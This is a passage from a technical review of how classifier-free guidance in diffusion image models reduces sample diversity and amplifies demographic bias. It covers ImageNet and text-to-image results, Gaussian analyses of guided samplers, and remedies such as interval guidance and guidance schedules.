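| 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1.5 | 5.74 | 119.3 | 2.98 | 208.0 |
| 2.0 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 3.0 | 21.03 | 225.5 | 15.93 | 377.4 |
| 5.0 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

The Inception Score keeps rising with the guidance weight, while FID, for which lower is better, improves briefly and then worsens. (The paper's text describes FID as "monotonically decreasing" between the two extremes, but its tables show it increasing.) FID has an optimum because it penalises any mismatch with the real images, whether the generated set is too broad or too narrow. An imperfect model produces some malformed pictures outside the range of real ones, and a little guidance makes these rarer. Further guidance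 also makes good but less typical pictures rarer, and shifts the average picture away from the real average.

A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the same fall and rise in FID. Suppose the real embeddings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unguided generator has the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.2. Its FID is 0.04. Guidance that reduces the standard deviation to 1 lowers FID to 0. If stronger guidance reduces the standard deviation to 0.6 and moves the mean to 0.3, FID rises to 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

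A model that reproduced the real distribution exactly would have its best FID at γ = 1. A slightly higher weight therefore helps by correcting the model's errors. The 128×128 model started with an FID of 7.27 and the 64×64 model with 1.80, so the 128×128 model had more to correct, which may be why guidance helped it much more.

More denoising steps did not prevent the deterioration. At γ = 5, the 128×128 model's FID was 21.55 with 128 steps and 21.45 with 1,024. Training the network without labels 50% of the time gave a worse trade-off than doing so 10% or 20% of the time.

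These figures alone do not prove a loss of diversity, because both scores have blind spots. At 128×128, γ = 1 and γ = 2 have similar FIDs of 7.27 and 7.86, although the Inception Score is 3.6 times as high at γ = 2. Ho and Salimans did not report recall. They relied on random samples, including sets from a single class, the malamute dog, and saw variety decrease as the weight rose. The recall figures for classifier guidance make a loss of diversity more credible.

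Colours also looked saturated under strong guidance, at γ = 4. Ho and Salimans did not explain why. The cause may be the overshoot in the bell-curve example, where a high weight moved the mean past the conditional peak. Saturation alone can worsen FID, because it makes generated images consistently different from real ones, even though it doesn't make them more like each other.

### Current text-to-image models

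Text-to-image models usually run at much higher weights than those that gave the best FID on ImageNet. Common defaults are 7.5 for early versions of Stable Diffusion and 3.5 for FLUX.1-dev. The same weight can have different effects in different models, so the ImageNet recall at γ = 5 does not predict how much diversity a text-to-image model loses at that weight.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, measured how much a user gains from requesting more pictures for the same prompt at γ = 1, 3.5 and 7 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. One of their benchmarks, GenEval2, splits each prompt into small requirements. A model that answers questions about images scores each requirement, and the picture's score is the geometric mean of those scores. Wang and colleagues generated 256 pictures per prompt and calculated the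 expected best score among k of them, a counterpart of pass@k for graded scores.

For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, γ = 7 gave the best result when k was 1. With a few more images, γ = 3.5 did better and stayed ahead, and with many more, even γ = 1 did better than γ = 7. The order reversed because higher guidance left fewer prompts with low but non-zero success rates. More prompts succeeded reliably, but more also failed in all 256 attempts. Extra attempts help with prompts that succeed occasionally, but not with those that always fail.

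Wang and colleagues ran six such comparisons, four with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and two with FLUX.1-dev. In five of them, γ = 7 left more prompts without a single success than γ = 1 did. Moderate guidance did better, and with FLUX.1-dev on GenEval2, γ = 3.5 stayed ahead at every number of images they tested.

These results measure useful variety, as judged by a benchmark, rather than how different the pictures look. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some failures at γ = 7 may come from visual artefacts that the automatic judge rejects. But artefacts cannot have spoiled most of the pictures, because γ = 7 had the highest average score for a single picture. The judge's false positives also accumulate in large samples, but Wang and colleagues report that their comparisons hold under a version of pass@k that is unaffected by them.

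More direct measures of diversity give similar results on older models. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) raised the guidance weight from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ImageNet as the reference, and found that recall and the Vendi score typically fell. *SPARKE* (2025) examines the trade-off in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with density, coverage and the Vendi score. Both papers propose remedies for lost diversity, which is a reason to choose settings where the loss is visible, but their results agree with the ImageNet sweeps.

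Generated images can vary little in ordinary use. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) reports that, without its proposed remedy, the model's Vendi score ranged from 1.51 to 2.05 across the complexity levels of the PartiPrompts collection. By that measure, repeated sampling gave the equivalent of about two distinct pictures or fewer. Guidance may not be responsible for all of this, because complex prompts allow less variation anyway. Isolating the effect of the weight would require a comparison with γ = 1 on the same prompts.

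A high default guidance weight is often a good choice for someone who wants a single picture, but it is a bigger drawback for someone who wants a varied set to choose from. In the GenEval2 test of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a weight of 3.5 preserved most of the benefit of extra samples, whereas a weight of 7 eventually did worse than no amplification as the number of samples grew.

The loss of diversity also depends on how developers trained the model. Many fast generators are made by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to produce in a few steps what its "teacher" produces in dozens. Wang and colleagues used DMD2, which trains the student to match the teacher's output distribution, to distill FLUX.1-dev into a four-step student that takes the guidance weight as an input. Late in training, with a weight of 7, the student did worse than the teacher once k reached 8, and by k =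 64 it was more than 11 points behind. With a weight of 3.5 it began ahead of the teacher and then fell behind, and with a weight of 1 its lead only narrowed. Even at a weight of 1, the student's pictures for each prompt became more alike as training continued, so distillation itself reduced diversity and guidance amplified the loss.

### Effects on who appears in the pictures

Ho and Salimans warned that lower diversity could cause harm in deployed models, particularly where parts of the data are underrepresented. A prompt such as "a portrait photo of a lawyer" does not specify a gender, so the share of women in the images depends on the model and its settings, including the guidance weight.

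Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separate the effect of the weight from the bias that a model already has. For each group they calculate

total bias = (share at γ − share at reference weight) + (share at reference weight − target share)

The first bracket is the guidance bias and the second is the model bias. The reference weight is 1 for an ordinary model. For a model that developers have adjusted to remove bias, it is the weight at which they made the adjustment. The target could be an even split or the proportions in the data.

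The text-to-image tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. In unmodified FLUX.2, gender bias increased with the guidance weight. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for fairness drifted away from its target when the weight changed, so a fairness result at one weight may not hold at another. Earlier studies had found that guidance amplified bias more for occupations associated with men than for those associated with women, and researchers do not yet understand why.

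The tilted distribution suggests when such a shift should occur. Suppose, as a simplification, that the log-ratio depends only on the gender shown. In this invented example, 70 per cent of the pictures for a prompt show men at γ = 1:

| Share of men without the prompt | Share at γ = 1 | Share at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 44% |

In the first row, the prompt makes men more likely and guidance exaggerates that change, so the entropy of the gender split falls from 0.61 to 0.26 nats. In the second row, the prompt does not affect the gender split, so guidance has no change to amplify. In the third, the prompt makes men less likely, so a higher weight reduces their majority and then reverses it. Guidance therefore does not always favour the majority group, although Kim and colleagues describe it doing so in unmodified models. They also observed less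 amplification when the group proportions with and without the prompt were similar, which is consistent with the second row. They prove that the tilted distribution keeps its group proportions at every weight if the guidance signal has the same distribution in each group.

Measuring these shifts reliably takes many pictures. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, designed an audit of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that fixes a prompt and changes only the weight, reusing the same starting noise each time. A classifier estimates the probability that each picture shows a person of masculine appearance. The auditor averages these probabilities at each weight and records the largest deviation from a reference value, such as one half. With N pictures at each of K weights, the estimate of that deviation has a margin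 of error of

ε = √( log(2K/α) / 2N )

where 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95 per cent confidence, a margin of five percentage points for five weights requires about 1,060 pictures per weight, or 5,300 for a single prompt. With only 100 pictures per weight the margin is 16 points. To reduce this cost, Rahman and colleagues train a small model to predict how the depicted attribute develops during denoising, so that the auditor does not have to generate every picture. The margin covers only sampling error, so any bias in the classifier's judgement of appearance comes on top of it.

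## Why guided diffusion models concentrate their samples

Guidance could reduce the variety of generated images in two ways. The tilted distribution may be narrower than the conditional distribution, and the sampler may reduce variety further because it does not draw from the tilted distribution, even when its scores are exact. Both effects can be calculated exactly when the distributions are Gaussian.

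### One bell curve

Suppose the conditional distribution is N(μ, 1), a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1, and the unconditional distribution is N(0, 4). With μ = 2, these are the bell curves of the first section at twice the scale. The tilted distribution at γ = 5 is proportional to p(x|c)⁵ / p(x)⁴. Raising a bell curve to a power multiplies its precision (1 divided by the variance) by that power, and multiplying curves adds their precisions. So

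precision = 5 × 1 − 4 × ¼ = 4

mean = (5 × 1 × μ) / 4 = 1.25μ

This gives a variance of 0.25, so the spread is again halved. The mean again overshoots because dividing by the unconditional curve pushes probability away from that curve's centre at zero.

Guidance narrows the spread of samples only if the unconditional curve is wider than the conditional one, since with equal widths it only shifts the samples. Much of the disagreement between the analyses below comes from this assumption about the widths.

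### Noising and tilting do not commute

To draw from the tilted distribution, a diffusion sampler would need the score of that distribution with the right amount of noise added at each level. Guidance instead adds noise to the conditional and unconditional distributions separately and then tilts the noisy versions. The order matters. In the example, noise of variance t turns the two curves into N(μ, 1 + t) and N(0, 4 + t), and at γ = 5 the two orders give:

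| Noise variance t | Tilt first, then add noise | Add noise first, then tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | mean 1.25μ, variance 0.25 | mean 1.25μ, variance 0.25 |
| 1 | mean 1.25μ, variance 1.25 | mean 1.47μ, variance 0.59 |
| 4 | mean 1.25μ, variance 4.25 | mean 2μ, variance 2 |

At high noise levels, the sampler therefore steers towards a target that is too narrow and too far out. As t grows, the mean of that target approaches 5μ. The two orders agree only when no noise is left, and by then the earlier steps have moved the samples. Pfrommer and colleagues credit Du and colleagues (2023) with first observing this mismatch.

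What guidance does sample from depends on the sampler. DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model) adds fresh random noise at every step. DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model) is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the starting noise. Without guidance, and with exact scores and very small steps, both produce the same distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved that with guidance they can differ greatly and that neither need match the tilted distribution. Their method gives these results for the example at γ = 5:

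| Distribution | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | μ | 1 | 1 |
| Tilted | 1.25μ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Guided DDPM | 1.33μ | 0.148 | 0.38 |
| Guided DDIM | 1.50μ | 0.004 | 0.06 |

DDIM narrows the samples most because it adds no noise to spread them out again after each contraction. Its variance in this example is 4^(1−γ), which shrinks exponentially with the weight. DDPM's fresh noise partly restores the spread, so at high weights its variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/γ and is about half that of the tilted distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran's example, with both means at zero and variances of 1 and 2, ranks the three variances in the same order. At γ = 5, they are 0.33 for the tilted distribution, 0.22 for DDPM and 0.06 for DDIM.

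They also showed that, in the limit of very small steps, one guided DDPM step equals two simpler steps in succession. The first is a predictor, an unguided DDIM step for the conditional distribution. The second is a corrector, a step of Langevin dynamics, which moves the sample along a score and adds random noise. Repeated long enough at one noise level, Langevin steps would sample from the distribution whose score they follow, which here is the tilt of the noisy distributions with weight 2γ − 1 rather than γ. This follows because twice the guided score at weight γ equals the conditional score plus the guided score at weight 2γ − 1.

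A nominal weight of 5 thus uses a corrector with weight 9. Guided DDPM takes only one corrector step at each noise level, so it never fully reaches the corrector's target distribution. When Bradley and Nakkiran added more corrector steps in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, image quality tended to improve and guidance appeared to strengthen.

The large gap between DDPM and DDIM in the table probably overstates the difference for real images. Bradley and Nakkiran report that the two samplers seem to behave similarly in practice, but leave open why. In a simulation with three clusters in a row, widening the clusters until they overlapped made the two samplers' results more alike. The predictor-corrector proof covers only DDPM, although deterministic sampling, as in DDIM, is more common.

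Some concentration may be useful. Bradley and Nakkiran trained a small network on a distribution with one dominant cluster and eleven minor ones, and it learned accurate scores only near the dominant cluster. Guidance at γ = 3 moved the samples to that cluster, which brought the learned model closer to one with exact scores. However, the minor clusters were part of the training distribution, so the gain in accuracy came with a loss of diversity between modes.

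### Classes with a single mode

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, analysed guidance for Gaussian mixtures in any number of dimensions. Each class is one bell curve, and all classes have the same width and shape. The unconditional distribution is the sum of the classes, and the scores are exact. They proved that guidance lowers the entropy of the output distribution for DDIM and, for both DDIM and DDPM, never lowers classification confidence, the probability that a sample belongs to the requested class. The confidence result also assumes round clusters whose centres lie in nearly perpendicular directions.

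Each class in this model has only one mode, so the entropy loss must come from within that mode. The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. The confidence result does not hold for every arrangement of clusters. Wu and colleagues found that, with three clusters in a line, the behaviour of classification confidence changes abruptly beyond a certain guidance strength.

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) considers two equally common classes on separate, mirror-image intervals, such as −2 to −1 and 1 to 2, with exact scores and a deterministic sampler. Throughout the requested class's interval, the conditional density is exactly twice the unconditional one. Because this ratio is constant, tilting leaves the conditional distribution unchanged at every positive weight. Guided samples still crowd towards the edge farthest from the other class,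 so the sampler causes all of the loss of diversity in this case.

The strength of guidance depends on which of the two classes the noisy sample resembles. When the sample looks much more like the wrong class, guidance pushes it towards the right one with about 2γ − 1 times the conditional score. When it looks equally like both, the unconditional score is nearly zero and the factor is about γ. Once the sample clearly belongs to the requested class, the conditional and unconditional scores agree and guidance has no further effect, but by then the sample has moved far from the other class. In the theorem's setting, the sample first moves past the outer edge of the interval and then returns to a point just inside it.

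Chidambaram and colleagues prove that nearly all samples end up in a strip next to the outer edge whose width is at most proportional to 1/√(log w), where w = γ − 1. This bound shrinks very slowly, only halving as w increases from 10 to 10,000, so the theorem does not imply that common weights already put every sample at the edge. Two overlapping bell curves with means 1 and −1 have no edge, and at high weights nearly all samples land beyond √w.

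Very high weights also produce malformed images because they push samples outside the interval, where the trained network has seen few examples and its scores may be wrong. Chidambaram and colleagues construct cases in which an arbitrarily small average error in the scores prevents samples from returning if the weight is high enough. The required weight barely rises as the error shrinks. They suggest using the highest weight at which samples do not swing out and back.

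These effects may be weaker for images, which have many thousands of dimensions. Pfrommer and colleagues summarise a 2025 analysis of two high-dimensional clusters by Pavasovic, Verbeek, Biroli and Mézard. In that analysis, guidance overshoots the mean and reduces the variance in any finite number of dimensions, but both distortions vanish as the number of dimensions goes to infinity. A plausible reason is that well-separated clusters in high dimension become distinguishable while the sample is still very noisy. Guidance then stops acting early, so ordinary denoising has time to correct the displacement.

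Guided image models do lose variety, so some assumption in that limit must fail for them. It may be the assumption that each condition has a single mode. A prompt such as "a dog" covers many breeds, poses and backgrounds, and a model with one cluster per condition cannot show whether guidance eliminates some of them.

### An early shift and a late contraction

Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, allow each prompt to have several modes. They model the conditional distribution as a mixture of bell curves of equal width and the unconditional distribution as a single, wider bell curve centred on zero. They assume exact scores and a deterministic sampler, and they divide sampling into three stages.

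In the first stage, noise hides the modes, and the conditional score mainly reflects their weighted mean. Guidance pulls the samples towards γ times that mean, so they move faster and farther out than they would without guidance. If one mode has 70 per cent of the probability and another has 30 per cent, the weighted mean lies nearer the first.

In the second stage, the modes become distinct and each sample moves towards one of them. For two modes whose means are equally far from zero, Jin and colleagues prove that some region of noisy samples leads to the weaker mode at every weight. They conclude that guidance does not suppress weak modes at this stage, and that weak modes lose samples because the first stage leaves too few near them. The theorem is slightly weaker than this conclusion, because it shows that part of the region leading to the weaker mode remains, but not that the region's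 boundary stays in place as the weight rises.

A companion result describes the early bias. Any sample within a certain distance of k times the weighted mean goes to the stronger mode, where k is any number above one. The proof's formula for that distance simplifies to

r(k) = ½ · k · (π₂ − π₁) · D

where π₂ and π₁ are the probabilities of the stronger and weaker modes and D is the distance between their centres. A higher guidance weight brings samples closer to a more distant multiple of the mean, for which the radius is larger. If the modes are equally likely, the radius is zero and this mechanism favours neither.

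In the third stage, each sample is close to one mode, and guidance strengthens the pull towards that mode's centre. Two nearby samples therefore end up closer together than they would without guidance. This is the same contraction as in the opening example, but it happens within each mode. The proof requires the modes to be well separated and narrower than the unconditional distribution.

Jin and colleagues tested the first and third stages on Stable Diffusion 3.5. To test the first, they compared guidance weights of 3 and 9 before and after a switch at 20 per cent of the denoising steps. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", a high early weight gave mostly bathrooms with large windows and cool colours, while a low one gave more varied rooms. For a parked bicycle, a high early weight made nearly all the bicycles face the same way. Jin and colleagues compared sample images but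 did not count the modes.

One test of late contraction started runs from identical noise, added small random disturbances after 20 per cent of the steps and compared the finished images. The mean squared difference was 0.0103 with a constant guidance weight of 3, but 0.0025 when the weight dropped to 1 in the middle and rose to 5 at the end. The smaller difference is consistent with stronger late contraction. But the schedules also differed in the middle, and the figures come from a single prompt, so the late weight may not explain the whole gap.

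The theory suggests a schedule that starts with a weight near 1, rises linearly to a peak halfway through and falls back, with the average weight unchanged. Jin and colleagues measured diversity by generating 16 pictures for each of 1,000 prompts and averaging the squared distances between the pictures' features. With ten denoising steps, the results were:

| Average γ | Diversity, constant weight | Diversity, scheduled weight | FID, constant weight | FID, scheduled weight |
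|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.066 | 1.092 | 28.3 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 1.101 | 1.158 | 29.3 | 27.7 |
| 7 | 1.105 | 1.196 | 32.9 | 28.5 |
| 9 | 1.081 | 1.223 | 39.0 | 30.3 |

The schedule gave more varied pictures at every weight tested. But diversity under constant guidance was slightly higher at γ = 9 than at γ = 3, so it did not fall steadily as the weight rose. Colour saturation doubled over the same range, so visual distortion may have increased the measured distances. Ten steps is also very few. At γ = 9, increasing to 20 steps raised diversity under constant guidance from 1.081 to 1.201, close to the schedule's 1.231. Part of the schedule's advantage at ten steps therefore comes from handling coarse steps better. The comparison also lacks a run at γ = 1.

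A further test moved the peak of the schedule while keeping the average weight at 7. Diversity was 1.221 with the peak at 20 per cent of the steps, 1.231 at 40 per cent, 1.196 at 60 per cent and 1.162 at 80 per cent. If early guidance were the main cause of lost diversity, the earliest peak should have produced the lowest diversity, but it produced the second highest. It also produced the poorest image quality, so artefacts may again have inflated the diversity score. If they did not, late contraction affects this measure more than the loss of modes does. The results support lowering the weight at both ends of the schedule more clearly than they support the three-stage explanation of why this works.

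### An exact solution with several modes

The stage-by-stage theorems give the direction of each effect but not the final distribution. Pfrommer and colleagues derived that distribution exactly for a similar model. In their model, the conditional distribution is a mixture of bell curves that have the same covariance and whose centres all lie R standard deviations from a common centre. The unconditional distribution is a single bell curve at that common centre, with the same covariance.

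Pfrommer and colleagues argue that in real models the conditional distribution is more complex than the unconditional one, because unconditional samples are much less realistic. In plots of features from an ImageNet model, conditional samples formed a distinct group for each class, while unconditional samples were less clearly separated. Older analyses usually treat the unconditional distribution as more complex because it is the sum of all classes.

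The solution starts from the velocity with which the deterministic sampler moves each noisy sample. In this model, guidance with weight γ produces exactly the velocity that an unguided sampler would use for a mixture whose modes are γ times as far from the common centre and have γ times the variance. An unguided sampler for this enlarged mixture would start from noise with γ times the usual variance, but the guided sampler starts from noise with the usual variance, which is too narrow.

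The final distribution is therefore the enlarged mixture multiplied by a correction for the narrow start:

p_γ(x) = enlarged mixture(x) × γ^(n/2) · exp( −((γ − 1)/2γ) · ‖z(x)‖² )

Here n is the number of dimensions and z(x) is the starting noise that the guided sampler would turn into x, with its length measured in standard deviations. The correction is largest where z(x) = 0, so it favours outputs close to the zero-noise sample, which is the image the sampler would produce if it started from exactly zero. Guidance therefore skews samples towards this one image, as well as exaggerating the features that distinguish each mode.

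With only one mode, the enlargement multiplies the variance by γ and the narrow start divides it by γ, so the two effects cancel and leave a displaced bell curve of the original width. This agrees with the earlier calculation for curves of equal width. Any concentration in this model therefore requires several modes.

One of Pfrommer and colleagues' examples has two equally likely modes at −3 and 3, each with standard deviation 1. At γ = 5, the enlarged modes lie at −15 and 15, each with standard deviation 2.24. By symmetry, each still receives half the samples, but the median sample on the right is at about 13.4 instead of 15 because the correction favours the inner side of the mode. The middle 68 per cent of samples there span about 3.1 units, compared with 2 without guidance. The mode is therefore wider in absolute terms but narrower relative to the distance between the modes.

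Unequal modes behave differently. If two modes are well separated in one dimension and the rarer one has probability π₁ without guidance, the closed form gives its guided share as

Φ( √γ · Φ⁻¹(π₁) )

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. For this model, the tilted distribution would give it π₁^γ / (π₁^γ + (1 − π₁)^γ). At γ = 5 these formulas give:

| Rarer mode's share at γ = 1 | Share in the tilted distribution | Share from the guided sampler |
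|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 12% | 29% |
| 30% | 1.4% | 12% |

The sampler preserves the rarer mode better than the tilted distribution does, but in the opening example it narrowed a single mode more. Because the sampler does not draw from the tilted distribution, its samples can be more or less diverse than that distribution, depending on whether diversity is lost between modes or within them.

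Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that the collapse has a limit. The correction factor never concentrates more sharply around the zero-noise sample than a bell curve with γ/(γ − 1) times the original variance. This multiple is 1.25 at γ = 5 and never falls below 1, so even a very large weight cannot reduce the factor to a single point. The theorem's upper bound on the variance is much looser. It allows a variance up to e^(γR²) times larger, so it guarantees almost no concentration.

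The limit applies to the correction factor, not to each mode's share. In the two-mode formula, a 40 per cent mode falls to 29 per cent at γ = 5 and 19 per cent at γ = 12, and its share approaches zero as the weight γ keeps rising. The decline is gradual enough that the rarer mode remains visible at ordinary weights, but the theorem does not guarantee it a minimum share.

### Tests on image models

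Pfrommer and colleagues tested these predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and two models they trained on ImageNet. The conditions were four ImageNet classes, such as golden retriever and fire engine, and four text prompts, such as "a ceramic teapot on a wooden table". They generated 10,000 samples for each condition at each weight, using weights from 0 to 12 and the same starting noises each time. They grouped the samples from γ = 1 into as many as 16 clusters and kept those assignments fixed as the weight changed.

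As the theory predicts, higher weights moved each cluster away from the unconditional mean, with no net movement in random perpendicular directions. This is a fairly weak test, because the direction in which movement was measured was chosen from the cluster's position at γ = 12, although separate samples were used for choosing and measuring. The shape of the clusters is more informative. High weights shortened each cluster's outer tail and left a longer tail towards the centre, as the correction factor predicts.

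Generating the zero-noise sample directly often produced flat or striped pictures, because the network had never been trained on a starting point without noise. Pfrommer and colleagues instead removed the coarse patterns from ordinary starting noise and kept the fine grain, by setting the lowest 75 per cent of spatial frequencies in each direction to zero. This produced typical, centred compositions. Ordinary guided samples came to resemble them as the guidance weight rose, although some variation remained.

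The most direct test of mode loss used FLUX-Klein-9B. Each prompt had two plausible outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right or a flower in one of two colours. The researchers kept the 29 of 54 candidate prompts for which both outcomes occurred reasonably often at γ = 1. They generated pictures from 512 starting noises at γ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12, reusing the same noises at every weight so that any change came from the weight. A vision-language model labelled the outcomes, and for left-right prompts the researchers corrected its bias by also showing it a mirror image of each picture.

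The theory predicts that the outcome shown by the zero-noise sample will become more common as the guidance weight γ increases. To identify that outcome, the researchers made eight pictures from the filtered noise at γ = 12 and required all eight labels to agree. In the main results for these prompts, the predicted outcome's share rose with the weight, but the other outcome still appeared at γ = 12.

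The main results cover only the five prompts with the largest increases among those that began nearly balanced, so they do not show the average effect. The prediction was also not fully independent of the result, because the eight pictures came from the guided sampler at the highest weight tested. If guidance favoured one outcome for an unrelated reason, those pictures would tend to show it too. But all eight pictures would rarely agree if the filtering had no effect, since even an outcome with a 70 per cent share would appear in all eight ordinary samples only about 6 per cent of the time. A fuller test would compare filtered and ordinary noise at γ = 1 for all 29 prompts.

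### Which assumptions decide the kind of loss

The theoretical results differ mainly because of the distributions they assume. For a deterministic sampler with exact scores, the cases with the clearest answers are:

| Conditional distribution | Unconditional distribution | Effect of guidance | At very high weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bell curve | A wider bell curve | Contraction within the mode | Spread approaches zero |
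| One bell curve | A bell curve of equal width | Displacement only | Spread is unchanged |
| One interval | Two separate intervals | Crowding at the outer edge | Spread approaches zero |
| Two unequal modes | One bell curve, as wide as each mode | Loss of the rarer mode | Rarer share approaches zero |

Whether guidance contracts a mode depends on how wide the mode is relative to the unconditional distribution. Jin and colleagues assume that the unconditional distribution is wider than each conditional mode, which is why they find that modes contract late in sampling. Pfrommer and colleagues assume equal widths but acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since unconditional images should vary much more than conditional ones. Their exact solution therefore probably understates how much diversity is lost within modes. Their limit on collapse also relies on the shared covariance, and they expect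 a limit for modes with different covariances to be more complicated and to depend on the data.

When one of two modes is more likely than the other, both theories predict that the weaker mode loses samples to the stronger one. When the modes are equally likely, Jin and colleagues' weighted mean favours neither, so it cannot explain why the samples for an evenly split prompt become unbalanced. The zero-noise sample can explain this, because real modes are rarely perfect mirror images and starting from zero may lead to one of them even when both are equally common.

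The analyses also assume that the model's scores are exact. Under that assumption, guidance distorts a correct model, whereas in practice it also suppresses the model's mistakes. The two-outcome test does not measure how much variety each mode loses, because it records only which outcome each picture shows.

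## Ways to guide diffusion models with less loss of diversity

Most methods for preserving diversity change the sampling process and leave the trained model unchanged. They turn guidance off for part of sampling, replace the unconditional prediction, add noise to the prompt or rework a finished sample. Others change training so that a fast student model keeps more diversity than it normally would when learning from a guided teacher.

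Any of these methods could raise diversity simply by weakening guidance, which users can already do by lowering the weight. A fair test therefore compares each method with the whole curve of quality against diversity that ordinary CFG produces as its weight varies. A method improves on CFG if it gives more diversity than any constant weight does at the same quality.

Few studies publish both full curves, but two partial tests are possible. The first is whether a remedy beats some constant weight on both precision and recall. If a higher weight raises precision but lowers recall, such a remedy cannot lie on the CFG curve. The second is whether a remedy has a lower FID than the best constant weight. Such a remedy is also off the curve, but this is weaker evidence because FID mixes fidelity with diversity, and researchers often tune a remedy's extra settings on FID. For example, *Variational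 Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026) adds a controller to three guidance methods and lowers FID in all twelve combinations of method and model. In one of them, recall rose from 0.520 to 0.612 but precision fell.

### Guiding only in the middle of sampling

In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) set γ = 1 while the image is very noisy, raise it to a constant value between two chosen noise levels, and return it to 1 at the end. The upper limit matters most for diversity because the layout of a picture forms at high noise, and guidance at that stage leads the samples towards a few "template images" for each prompt. In a one-dimensional example with exact scores, γ = 6 at every noise level almost eliminated one of two modes, and switching guidance off at high noise restored it.

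Restricting guidance to part of the sampling process has a different effect from lowering the weight, as the bell curves of the previous section show. If a deterministic sampler applies γ = 5 only once the noise variance has fallen below 1, the samples have a standard deviation of 0.39 and a mean of 1.23μ, compared with 0.06 and 1.50μ when it applies γ = 5 throughout. A constant weight of about 2.4 gives the same spread but a mean of 1.44μ, which is about twice as far from μ.

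Kynkäänniemi and colleagues searched for the best settings with and without a guidance interval on ImageNet at 512×512 pixels. For EDM2-S, a small image model, the interval improved the best FID from 2.23 (at γ = 1.4) to 1.68 (at γ = 2.1). For EDM2-XXL, the largest version, it improved the best FID from 1.81 to 1.40, with guidance at only 6 of the 32 steps. They also varied γ from 1 to 4 in steps of 0.1 and plotted precision against recall. At the best settings, the interval shifted the curve toward higher recall with little effect on precision.

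The method saves computation because the sampler needs no unconditional prediction outside the interval, which made sampling over 20 per cent faster in Stable Diffusion XL. It also adds two settings to tune. The lower limit has little effect, so a user can set it to zero, find the best upper limit and then raise the lower one to save time. The best range differs between models. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose the range for Stable Diffusion XL, with γ = 16, by looking at the pictures, and it was wider than the one for ImageNet.

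*Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) supports this result. It plots precision and recall for 10,240 images per setting and finds that limiting guidance to an interval preserves diversity better than ordinary CFG. The paper's own method, which adjusts the guidance weight to the state of each sample, covered about as wide a range of recall as CFG, with better precision.

### A schedule derived from the sampler's distribution

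Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, start from theory. They derive the distribution that a deterministic guided sampler produces when the weight γ(t) varies over time:

p_guided(x) ∝ p(x|c) · exp( −½ ∫ β(t) · (γ(t) − 1) · D(t) dt )

Here β(t) is the rate at which noise is added at time t, and D(t) depends on how the conditional and unconditional log-densities differ along the path that leads to x. In a standard model β rises from 0.1 to 20, so with a constant weight, the factor multiplying D is 200 times larger at the noisiest end than at the cleanest. That ratio probably overstates the imbalance, because D is small under heavy noise, where the two distributions nearly coincide. Jiang and Ma acknowledge that their schedule ignores variation in D.

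The schedule is

γ(t) = 1 + C · (γ̄ − 1) · (1 − ᾱ) · √ᾱ / β(t)

where γ̄ is the average weight, ᾱ falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 for pure noise, and C keeps the average at γ̄. Dividing by β evens out the contributions over time. The factor √ᾱ favours times when the sample already contains some of the picture, and 1 − ᾱ reduces guidance near the end, where small errors in the network's noise prediction become large errors in the score. Guidance is again strongest in the middle.

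Jiang and Ma first checked the theory on ten points around a circle, where the condition makes four neighbouring points twice as likely as the rest. Exact sampling of the tilted distribution would keep those four equally common. At γ = 9, constant guidance made the rarest of the four 10 per cent as common as the most common. A simplified version of the schedule raised that figure to 81 per cent.

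They then ran constant guidance, interval guidance, an earlier smooth schedule and their own schedule on three Stable Diffusion models, with the same average weight for each method. The quality measures include the CLIP score, an automatic measure of prompt adherence, and ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer. These are some of the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with eight denoising steps:

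| Method | Average γ | CLIP score | ImageReward | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7 | 31.29 | −0.104 | 5.40 |
| Derived schedule | 7 | 31.08 | −0.115 | 5.71 |
| Constant | 11 | 31.38 | −0.032 | 5.18 |
| Derived schedule | 11 | 31.27 | −0.026 | 5.34 |

At the same average guidance weight, the derived schedule produces more varied images than constant guidance but follows prompts slightly less closely. When CLIP scores are nearly equal (31.29 and 31.27), constant guidance is marginally more diverse, so by that measure the schedule only moves to another point on the same trade-off between diversity and prompt adherence. When ImageReward scores are nearly equal, however, the schedule is more diverse in both pairs, which suggests that it improves the trade-off.

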